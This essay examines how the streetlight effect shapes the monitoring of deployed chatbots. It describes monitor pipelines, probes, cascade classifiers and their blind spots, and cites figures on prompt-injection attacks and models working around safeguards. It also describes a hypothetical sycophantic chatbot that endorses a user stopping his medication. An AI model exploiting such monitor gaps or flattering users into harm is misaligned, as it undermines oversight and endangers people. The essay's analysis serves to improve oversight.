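# The Streetlight Effect in Monitoring Deployed AI

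## The streetlight effect and how deployed AI is monitored

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be, and then treating the results as complete. The name comes from a joke about a drunkard who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp. Writers on medicine, economics and the social sciences have long used the joke to describe a weakness in measurement, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence.

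Deployment monitoring is the measurement of what chatbots and other AI systems do once real people use them. The easiest kind uses signals, which are numbers or labels that software computes from a system's logs. A toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer. Keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) flag suspicious messages, and users rate answers with a thumbs up or down. The concern is that companies concentrate on signals like these while some serious failures don't show up in them. Outsiders can't easily tell how true this is, because developers publish only part of what they monitor.

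### The drunkard's search

In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioral sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan told a joke about a drunkard who searches under a lamp for a house key he dropped some distance away. Asked why he doesn't look where he dropped it, he replies that it's lighter under the lamp. Kaplan called this the principle of the drunkard's search and thought it spoiled much work in behavioral science. The joke is older than his book. A mailing-list post titled *Joke* reprints a version from *Boys' Life* of October 1932, in which a sober man hunts for a five-dollar bill one block from where he lost it, and a 1945 version with a drunk.

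The modern name comes from the journalist David Freedman, who used it in his book *Wrong* (2010) and in a *Discover* article of the same year, *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*. Freedman complained that scientists, often unable to measure what they care about, measure a surrogate that gives clean numbers and hope it is relevant.

Searching under the lamp is sometimes forgivable, because the rest of the street may be too dark to search. Freedman concedes that scientists often have no choice. The drunkard would make a worse error if he found nothing under the lamp and concluded that he had never lost a key.

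An empty search is stronger evidence that a fault is absent when the search was more likely to find it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a certain fault, and runs a monitor that never raises a false alarm. If the monitor would catch the fault 95% of the time, a month without alarms cuts the probability of the fault to about 5%. If it would catch the fault only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%. The dashboard looks the same in both cases. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a French AI safety center's textbook, describes the same asymmetry in tests of AI models, which can confirm that a model behaves in some way but cannot conclusively prove that it never does.

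### How it differs from Goodhart's law

The streetlight effect is different from Goodhart's law, though people often confuse them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, is that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim for it. If a school's funding depends on exam results, for example, the school starts teaching to the exam, and the results become a worse measure of what pupils know. The streetlight effect can occur without this pressure, because a measure that nobody is trying to influence can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing.

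*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a paper on automated decisions in public services, contains examples of both problems. Child welfare caseworkers manipulated the inputs to a risk-scoring algorithm to get the outcome they wanted, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The paper also warns that evaluators may undervalue the dignity and autonomy of the people concerned because they are hard to measure. This is an example of the streetlight effect, and it would remain even if every caseworker entered honest data.

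The distinction matters for AI because the two problems have different remedies. Much of the writing on AI evaluation is about the Goodhart problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), for example, surveys failures of evaluation and safety as cases of "proxy measurement under optimization pressure". Keeping a measure secret or changing it often may help against that pressure, but neither helps with a failure that no one is measuring.

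### An example from cardiology

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death. They had drugs that suppressed the extra beats and portable recorders that could count them, but they did not know whether the drugs prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The trial's investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra beats subsided. By March 1989 that was 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). So by the easy measure, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and soon stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying.

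The final analysis appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarized it. That is 8.3% against 3.5%. Arrhythmia, the very thing the drugs were meant to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Meanwhile the rates of fainting, angina, heart failure and repeat heart attacks among survivors did not differ between the groups. A doctor who watched all of those and left out deaths would have noticed nothing wrong. (Freedman's article puts it more dramatically, with patients on the drugs only a third as likely to survive. In the trial about 92% of them were alive at the end of follow-up, against 96.5% on placebo.)

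A trial in 1980 had already produced a warning. Investigators gave a related drug, lorcainide, or a placebo to 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. Nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a paper on statistical practice, reports that heart recordings from week six showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of 24 patients on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo. These recordings excluded the patients who had died. The investigators called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. They attributed the deaths to chance and did not publish until 1993, as *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts.

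CAST is partly an example of the streetlight effect, because doctors prescribed the drugs widely for years based on heart recordings, before a large trial had counted the deaths. It is also close to an example of Goodhart's law, because the link between extra beats and death no longer held once doctors used drugs to target the beats. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guideline writers applied CAST's finding to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data.

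### Constructs and proxies

In social science, a construct is something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as a patient's risk of sudden death. A proxy is an observable quantity used in its place, such as extra heartbeats per hour. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct that people say it captures.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, use a personality test to explain construct validity. A questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity only if people who score high also act like extraverts in ordinary life. AI research has often skipped this check. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few measure capabilities rigorously,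 even though researchers design these tests with care and run them under controlled conditions. Live monitoring lacks those controls because it relies on whatever people type.

### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a chatbot has been agreeing with a man for several weeks that his medication dulls his mind. He writes, "I stopped the tablets like we discussed and I feel so much clearer," and the chatbot congratulates him. Monitoring varies between companies, but a typical system has seven steps: a log, an automatic score, a threshold, a flag, human review, action and a published total. The system could miss this exchange at any of them.

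It must first be logged, which probably happens if the man uses the developer's own app. If he uses another company's product that runs on the same model, the developer may have no record of it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes complaints of this kind from people who do this monitoring. Some could see little of what outside applications do with a model's inputs and outputs. Others did not know which AI services their own colleagues were using on personal devices.

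Next, software scores the text. An online course from ApX Machine Learning describes a common setup in which keyword lists, classifiers and embeddings (strings of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) check the user's message on its way to the model. *Measuring LLM Quality, Safety and Performance*, a guide from Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring tools, adds that most scores used in production have no correct answer to compare against, because live traffic does not include one. Most of these scores also apply to a single event. The man's message is polite and cheerful, so its toxicity score is close to zero. It is alarming because of the earlier conversations, which a score for one message does not take into account.

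Perhaps the company also has a classifier for medical harm, which gives the exchange 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 0.8, the classifier doesn't flag the exchange, and from then on the score counts the same as zero.

With a lower threshold, the exchange would be flagged and queued for human review, along with many harmless ones. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that badly calibrated monitors can produce streams of alerts that nobody can act on, and staff stop trusting them. Some teams ignore the monitor or switch it off. Even a diligent reviewer who reads only the flagged message may mistake it for good news.

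If the reviewer does see a problem, somebody has to act on it. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Finally, the company may publish a total, such as the number of accounts it has banned for misuse. That total would not include the man, because he broke no rule.

Suppose he then relapses and is hospitalized. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information used in monitoring into three kinds: data on how developers' models are integrated and used, on usage within particular applications, and on impacts and incidents. The hospital admission belongs to the last kind, and it may not appear in the company's logs. Someone would have to report it or a journalist would have to find it. A workshop participant told the NIST team that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

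Losses at the early steps are the hardest to notice, because each later step works only on what the earlier ones pass along. A company can audit its reviewers' decisions by rereading the flagged messages, but it cannot reread conversations it never logged.

### What a published total can mean

We can count the losses using three more terms, prevalence, precision and recall. If 200 of 100,000 conversations contain dangerous medical advice, the prevalence of the problem, its true share of all conversations, is 0.2%. A monitor flags 500 of the conversations, and reviewers correctly find such advice in 50 of them. The monitor's precision, the share of flagged items that are true problems, is 50 out of 500, or 10%. Its recall, the share of true problems that it flags, is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

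The company sees the 500 flags and the 50 confirmed cases. It does not see the 200. If reviewers check only what the monitor has flagged, they never meet the other 150 cases, an omission that statisticians call verification bias. With accurate reviewers, the number of confirmed cases follows a simple formula:

confirmed cases = conversations × prevalence × recall

Here that is 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.25 = 50. If the next quarter has the same number of conversations but only 25 confirmed cases, dangerous advice may have become half as common. It may also be as common as before, but in new wording that the classifier catches half as often. Both explanations fit the count equally well, so distinguishing them requires a separate estimate of recall or prevalence.

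### What could be monitored

The example so far has covered only one kind of failure. Rao and colleagues used 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 to draw up a broader set of six categories, along with a long list of barriers to monitoring. The questions in the table are theirs, slightly shortened, and the examples are illustrations for a chatbot.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
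| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Accuracy of answers after a model update |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Outages and response times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Whether users can tell a guess from a fact |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to get instructions for a weapon |
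| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Whether the company keeps the records a law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether months of use leave people better off |

A server log records response times, but not whether a user is better off after six months. The example of the man with the tablets belongs mainly in the rows on human factors and large-scale impacts. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human-factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored. The evidence is modest because it counts what people wrote and talked about, and companies may measure things that they never discuss in public. The NIST team also left out measurements of society at large, such as broad economic trends.

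### Earlier uses of the idea in AI safety

Several writers have applied the streetlight effect, or something very like it, to AI safety. In December 2024, John Wentworth applied it to the choice of research problems in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post about the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He claimed that most researchers and activists in AI safety are "searching for their metaphorical keys under the streetlight".

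*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) doesn't use the term "streetlight effect", but it makes a related argument about regulation, that governments will neglect harms that are hard to study if they act only on existing evidence. Its example is social bias. Openly hostile statements about a group are usually easy to spot, and developers can train a model not to make them. The same model may still express subtler bias in the words and associations it uses for different people. Counting hostile statements would then show an improvement without measuring the subtler bias.

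The phrase "streetlight effect" appears in the title of a talk by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, PhilTech Talks' *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, whose abstract closely matches that of the paper with Young. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize questionnaire-style tests, in which researchers describe a hypothetical situation to a language model and ask what it would do. They argue that the answers are a poor guide to the behavior of AI agents, which are models that software equips with tools and memory so that they can act. They cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when running as agents, though they call the evidence preliminary. Questionnaires are tempting because they are easier to set up, need much less computing power, and produce answers that are easy to grade. These are tests that researchers set up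 themselves, not logs of systems in daily use, but anyone who runs a monitor would recognize the temptation to check what is easiest to check.

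## Why cheap signals are chosen

Companies rely on cheap signals mostly for reasons of money, time or law. Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses them. One participant in the NIST workshops said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," and a team in that position will probably start with whatever its software already counts. Participants also named the streetlight effect as a major challenge. Rao and colleagues took these remarks from notes on the workshops, which had more than 250 participants. The remarks show what practitioners worry about, but not how much each worry affects what companies do.

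### The cost of reading everything

The most thorough automatic check is to have a second language model read every conversation. This could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They study a cheaper option called a probe, a small classifier that reuses numbers the chatbot's model already computed while reading the user's message. Their best probes recognized requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a full language model did, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

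Some companies do use slower monitors that need more computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model that reasons through the company's safety rules before classifying a piece of content. In some launches, this reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI finds it hard to run the model on everything on a platform, so it first uses small, fast classifiers to select the content the model will assess.

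Monitoring costs much more when each message has to be read in context. Suppose a conversation has 40 messages of 100 words each. A check that reads each message once reads 4,000 words. A check that rereads the whole conversation after every new message reads 100 + 200 + … + 4,000 = 82,000 words, about 20 times as many. If the conversation doubles in length, the first figure doubles and the second roughly quadruples. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe the same pattern for monitors of AI agents. A company can save money by rereading less often, but then it notices problems later. Rereading is especially expensive in cases like that of the man who stopped his tablets after weeks of conversation.

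Workshop participants mentioned human reviewers and long tasks by AI agents among the expenses. One said that either monitoring must become "cheap enough to be practical" or companies must be willing to pay more.

### The cost of knowing the right answer

To measure how often a system is wrong, someone has to find out the right answers, which can be hard even when they exist, as in medicine. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write that the true labels for software that predicts diagnoses and risks are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once the software is in use. People therefore use substitutes such as billing codes, lab results, or readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. These arrive sooner but can become less reliable over time. For instance, if a hospital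 changes how it bills, the software's measured accuracy may change even though the patients' health has not.

Dolin and colleagues describe much of the existing monitoring as manual and sporadic. They cite a 2024 review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, a paper on medical datasets in poorer countries, seems to describe the same finding more narrowly, as the share of regulatory dossiers that included a prospective study for surveillance after sale. According to a newer count in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, manufacturers reported a related kind of plan for 16.7% of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Such a plan sets out in advance how the manufacturer will modify the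 software and check the changes. These figures cover only what manufacturers put in documents, so they leave out any monitoring that hospitals do on their own.

Chatbots are even harder to monitor, and Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave them out. A patient's diagnosis usually becomes clear eventually, but if a chatbot advises someone to leave a marriage, there may never be a label showing whether the advice was good.

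Labels also affect which classifiers a company has. OpenAI explains that building a traditional classifier means collecting thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content by hand, and retraining it whenever the company changes its rules. Once trained, the classifier costs little to run. A company that suspects a new kind of harm therefore has to weigh an existing signal that is nearly free against a new one that requires a labeling project first.

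### Privacy and the law

Conversations with chatbots can contain medical, sexual and financial details, and a company that reads them closely intrudes on its users. Several workshop participants asked how to review logs without this intrusion. A toxicity score avoids part of the problem, because software can compute it without anyone seeing the text. Some ways of summarizing logs also protect individuals, but they lose detail. The evidence in the case of the man and his tablets is weeks of private remarks about his health. Even a company that has such logs may be unable to show them to an outside expert, because the law can require the user's consent and contracts with business customers can forbid sharing.

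The law also directs attention to the content and uses it names. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has categories for prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency duties. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco acknowledge that such categories make an otherwise unmanageable problem easier to handle, but warn against taking them for a complete account of the risks. A company that must demonstrate compliance has good reason to measure the named things first, but legal pressure doesn't guarantee that it will. One workshop participant said that people can adapt models to generate child sexual abuse material and that many organizations "are not monitoring for that".

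### Comparison and competition

Many people who ask about AI safety want a number. Gasser and colleagues point out that regulators want definite thresholds, policymakers want indicators they can interpret, and organizations choosing between AI tools want ratings they can compare. A refusal rate that falls from 3% to 2% is easier to put on a chart than a reviewer's account of twenty troubling conversations, even if the account is more useful.

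Charts also discourage companies from improving the measure. If a company widens its definition of medical harm in March, the count jumps and nobody can compare it with February's, so it is simpler to keep the old definition.

The "measurement trap" in the essay's title refers mainly to Goodhart's law, since Gasser and colleagues worry most about models and companies that adapt to tests. But their objection to combined scores also applies to the streetlight effect. A model can become safer in one respect and worse in another, and a single score hides this. They recommend keeping several measures separate and letting evaluation frameworks expire unless someone revalidates them.

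Competition also discourages thorough monitoring. Workshop participants said that customers have little reason to pay extra for monitoring, that developers like to move fast, and that companies lack incentives to report incidents. A company that discovers a new kind of harm may have to fix it and explain it to the public, while a rival that never looked does not.

### When past finds set the next budget

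These pressures affect where a company looks first. It may then go on looking there because of what it finds. Suppose a company has a fixed number of reviewer hours each quarter and divides them according to the cases that reviewers found in the previous quarter:

cases found = hours spent × cases found per hour

next quarter's hours for a harm = total hours × (cases of that harm ÷ cases of all harms)

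In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 hours of review time each quarter. Reviewers find 4 cases of abusive language an hour, but they would find only 1 case of dangerous medical advice an hour, because they would have to read whole conversations. In the first quarter, the company spends all its hours on abuse and finds 4,000 cases of it and no dangerous advice. Because of those results, it spends all its hours on abuse again in the second quarter, and likewise in the third. It has then found 12,000 cases of abuse, and it estimates the amount of dangerous advice as zero when it should record it as unknown. The outcome would be the same if reviewers could find 50 cases of dangerous advice an hour, because nobody is looking for them.

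A small initial effort doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the company starts with 100 hours on medical advice:

| Quarter | Hours on abuse | Abuse found | Hours on medical advice | Dangerous advice found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 3,600 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 973 | 3,892 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 993 | 3,972 | 7 | 7 |

By the fourth quarter, medical advice gets less than two hours. Yet each hour spent on it still yields one case, the same rate as at the start. Someone who saw only the last column would think dangerous advice had fallen by 93%.

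Few managers would follow this rule exactly, and complaints or news stories can interrupt it. But a team that must justify its budget with confirmed cases is in a similar position.

### A precedent in policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a feedback loop in software that decides where to send police. The software learns from recorded crime, but officers mostly discover crime where the software has sent them.

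Ensign and colleagues' simplest model has one officer, two regions and an urn of red and black balls, one color for each region. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the region of that color and puts the ball back. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of that color, which makes another visit to that region more likely. Ensign and colleagues generously assume that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in whichever region he visits.

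Even so, the urn model doesn't recover the true crime rates. If the two regions have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each color were there at the start. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding crime in one region and 11% in the other, then with probability 1 the model eventually sends the officer only to the second region, although the right split would be close to even. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, the busiest region ended up with all of the police, when it should have received 56.7% and the next busiest the rest.

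Crime reports from residents reduce the error, because they can come from places where no officer has been, but they don't remove it. The nearest equivalent in chatbot monitoring is a user's complaint, and a user who doesn't know that anything is wrong, like the man who felt clearer without his tablets, is unlikely to complain.

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If the officer visits region A on 90% of days, the software should discard 90% of the crimes he discovers there and only 10% of those he discovers in region B. Two regions with equal crime rates then have equal counts. A company can get much the same result by dividing the cases it finds by the hours it spent looking. In the third quarter of the example, this gives 4 cases an hour for abuse and 1 for medical advice, the same as in the first quarter, so the apparent fall in dangerous advice disappears.

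The correction can't estimate a harm that received no review hours, because it would have to divide zero by zero. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may also fail if officers don't discover crime in proportion to how much there is. This matters for chatbots because a reviewer recognizes an insult more easily than a wrong medication dose.

### An experiment with mountains and gems

The loop described so far results from a fault in the budget rule. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can also get stuck when each of them responds rationally to accurate information.

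In an online experiment, 180 participants played 720 rounds in groups of five. In each round the players saw five mountains, each hiding one kind of gem. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. The players took turns choosing a mountain, and could choose one that another player had already picked. Everyone then saw which gems the chosen mountains held, and the players chose a second time. Each player kept the value of both gems, and sharing a mountain didn't reduce anyone's reward. In some rounds the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem before play began.

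When the experimenters revealed a ruby, the groups did worse than when they had no information. Their earnings fell by about 5%. The share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and in rounds that contained a diamond they were 56% less likely to find one. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, while revealing a diamond helped a great deal.

In one set of values from the experiment, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, and an unknown mountain was worth 4 on average. A player who takes the known ruby twice earns 12. A player who explores first and then takes the better of the two gems can expect 4 + 7 = 11, so each player does better by staying with the ruby. But if one player explores and finds a diamond, the other four can take it too. With one explorer, the group can expect to earn 63 in total, against 60 if everyone takes the ruby, because the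 explorer loses 1 on average and each of the others gains 1.

Something similar happened in the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and the gene APOA1. The link drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists did not identify the gene that causes the disease, ABCA1, until 1999. Hoelzemann and colleagues studied thousands of diseases and estimate that those with a moderately promising early gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak early leads. A simple comparison gives 11 points, while the 16-point estimate uses the overlap between human and mouse genes to estimate the causal effect.

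These studies are about finding valuable things, not faults, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring. They do suggest that a fairly good signal, such as a toxicity classifier that catches real abuse, may discourage further search more than a useless one. If one company spent heavily to discover a new kind of failure and published it, its rivals could then check for it at little cost.

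Competition weakened the effect in the experiment, which seems to contradict the workshop participants, but it was a kind of competition that drives people away from crowded choices. When only the first three players to choose a mountain were paid, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though it still reduced exploration. When only one player was paid, the effect disappeared. AI companies have no such reason to avoid a signal that others use, because a toxicity classifier is just as useful to a company when another company has one.

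### When it is right to search the cheap places first

Starting where problems are easiest to find is often sensible. A company that wants to find as many problems as possible should spend each hour where it will find the most. In the earlier example, an hour spent on abuse yielded four times as many cases as an hour spent on medical advice, so abuse was the right place to begin.

The advantage usually shrinks as reviewers deal with the obvious cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the work on abuse goes like this, while an hour on medical advice always finds 1 case:

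| Hours spent on abuse | Cases found per hour in this stretch | Average per hour so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 251–500 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 501–750 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 751–1,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The company should switch from abuse to dangerous advice after 500 hours, when it would find only 0.8 cases of abuse in the next hour, compared with 1 case of dangerous advice. Over the quarter it would then find 1,500 cases of abuse and 500 of dangerous advice, or 2,000 in all, compared with 1,800 if it looked only for abuse. A manager who looks at averages will never switch, because even after 1,000 hours the average for abuse is 1.8 cases per hour, which is still higher than the 1 per hour for dangerous advice.

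So far, every case has counted the same. If one case of dangerous medical advice does as much harm as five cases of abuse, an hour spent on medical advice is worth 5 abuse cases from the beginning, and the company should start there.

The company doesn't know that an hour on medical advice finds 1 case until it tries. It can find out without missing many cases of abuse. If it moves the last 50 hours from abuse to medical advice, it misses about 20 cases of abuse and gets its first estimate of the problem with medical advice.

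Cheap checks can also reduce how often a company needs expensive ones. Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage system in which a probe scores every message. The system treats very low scores as harmless and very high scores as harmful, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the messages in between. One such system had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. This is a strong argument for cheap signals, since the company loses no accuracy on the problem it is looking for.

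The system depends on the probe, its first stage, because Flash can't catch an attack that the probe has already classified as harmless. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe, trained on short messages, did badly on long ones, so they had to design new kinds. Their system also screens for only one harm, help with cyberattacks, which was chosen in advance.

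## What developers publish about their monitoring

Companies have strong reasons to rely on signals that are easy to measure. To check whether they do, outsiders depend mainly on what the companies publish. These documents lean moderately toward offensive and dangerous content, which classifiers can score easily, but they are weak evidence about monitoring. Much of the detail is in system cards, which cover developers' tests and safeguards for a model at its release and so mostly describe how the model behaved before the public used it.

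A company may also monitor problems that it never writes about. A gap in its documents shows only that it didn't publish something.

### What release reports cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey. It scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, each on seven topics. A report got 0 for a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

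The average report scored about 4 of a possible 21 points. Sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence, received 23% of the points, more than any other topic. It would have received 14% if developers had covered all seven topics equally.

The table combines the quarterly scores of Reuel and colleagues into yearly averages, weighted by the number of reports.

| Topic | 2022 (17 reports) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) |
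|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
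| Sensitive content's share of all points | 19% | 23% | 25% | 27% |

The average score for sensitive content fell by just over a quarter between 2022 and 2025. The total for all topics fell by half, so sensitive content made up a larger share of the total. Adding up scores is crude because the step from 0 to 1 may not add the same amount of information as the step from 2 to 3.

The mix of developers also changed from year to year, so a newcomer that reported very little could pull down the average even if the others reported as much as before. Reuel and colleagues therefore compared successive releases by the same developer, and still found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported its bias tests well for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. But the 11 reports from the third quarter of 2025 scored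 higher on both sensitive content and bias than those from any quarter since early 2023.

Companies also differ in which topics they favor. OpenAI's reports scored higher on bias (1.47) than on sensitive content (1.29), while Anthropic's scored slightly higher on sensitive content (1.33) than on bias (1.22). Google's scored 2.0 on both. Meta's highest score by far was 2.75, for environmental costs. These scores would be more alike if every company had measured only what a toxicity classifier can measure.

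Reuel and colleagues also examined 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties such as academic researchers. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reporting. This comparison probably favors the third parties, because Reuel and colleagues found many of the third-party papers by searching for each topic by name. A paper about bias will nearly always explain how it tested for bias, while a release report has many other things to cover.

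Outside researchers have a streetlight effect of their own. They mostly test popular models, chiefly American ones and then Chinese ones. They can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but they depend on its developer to disclose how much electricity its training used or what its moderators earn. Only 15 of the 186 release reports contained anything on the working conditions of data workers and moderators. Moderators are among the people who review what the classifiers flag, so the public knows very little about that step of the pipeline.

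### Hard to measure, or awkward to publish

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. Some of the interviewees' explanations fit the streetlight effect well. One said that people know more about how to measure sensitive content, while other topics are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Another said there were no evaluations for bias because bias depends so much on context.

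Other interviewees described a different motive. One said that businesses worry about their reputations and "tend to be very focused on toxicity", because their models of corporate risk already include it. An abusive chatbot makes a more memorable screenshot than one that gives slightly worse answers to speakers of one dialect, even if the second problem affects far more people. An interviewee from a company said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

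Environmental impact is the clearest case of a gap that the streetlight effect can't explain. It was the best-reported topic in 2022, so developers evidently knew how to report it, but by 2025 it scored 0.23. "The environment has become a touchy subject," one interviewee said, and companies that don't want to look bad report nothing. A company that rents computers may also not know where they are or how its provider generates the power, but that was true in 2022 as well.

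If companies don't report on privacy because nobody has a good test, researchers need to invent one. If companies have the numbers but prefer not to publish them, a better test won't change that, but a legal requirement might. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their survey. They chose topics that a developer can often assess without knowing how people will use the model, and left out effects on trust, inequality and society that depend on use. The case of the man who stopped taking his tablets doesn't fit clearly under any of the seven topics. A developer could score 3 on all of them without publishing anything about whether months of conversation leave people better or worse off. Reuel and colleagues also scored only how much detail a report gave,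 not the quality of its tests.

### Six figures from a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows what a recent report contains. The card is dated September 1 and is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic has since released a successor, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table lists six of the card's measurements and what each one counts. "API" means the model that other companies build on, without any added instructions. "App" means Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, where the model receives Anthropic's standing instructions.

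| What Anthropic measured | Result | Unit | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% (API), 99.53% (app) | Prompt | Test prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% (API), 0.34% (app) | Prompt | Test prompts in the same areas and languages |
| Appropriate behavior in conversations about child safety | 84% (API), 100% (app) | Conversation | Test conversations |
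| Successful attacks by hidden instructions in coding tasks, with extra protection on | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios | Attempt or scenario | An automated attacker |
| Defensive security work wrongly blocked | Significantly less than with Fable 5 | Session | A sample of real traffic to two older models |
| Working around safeguards during internal use | Fewer than 0.01% | Completion (a response by the model) | Anthropic's monitoring of internal use |

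Only the measurements of blocked security work and internal use come from real traffic, which is to be expected because Anthropic describes the card as a report on pre-deployment evaluations. The measurement of blocked security work covers false alarms, so it can show that the safeguards interfere less with honest programmers, but not how many attackers get through.

The test results depend heavily on where people use the model. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of harmless responses on the API of the five recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, but in the app it was within 0.01 percentage points of the best. It failed on 5.33% of the harmful test prompts on the API, about 11 times its 0.47% failure rate in the app. A reader who knows only one of these figures could easily misjudge the model.

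Neither figure measures how often the model gives harmful help to real users. Anthropic ran these tests without some of the protections in its products, such as real-time probes and offline monitoring, so the true rate could be lower. The true rate also depends on what share of real requests are harmful. Suppose the model fails on 0.47% of harmful requests, as it did in the app test. It would then give harmful help about 5 times per million requests if 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and 47 times per million if 1 in 100 is. Finding the actual share requires looking at live traffic. Real requests may also be easier or harder to handle than the test prompts.

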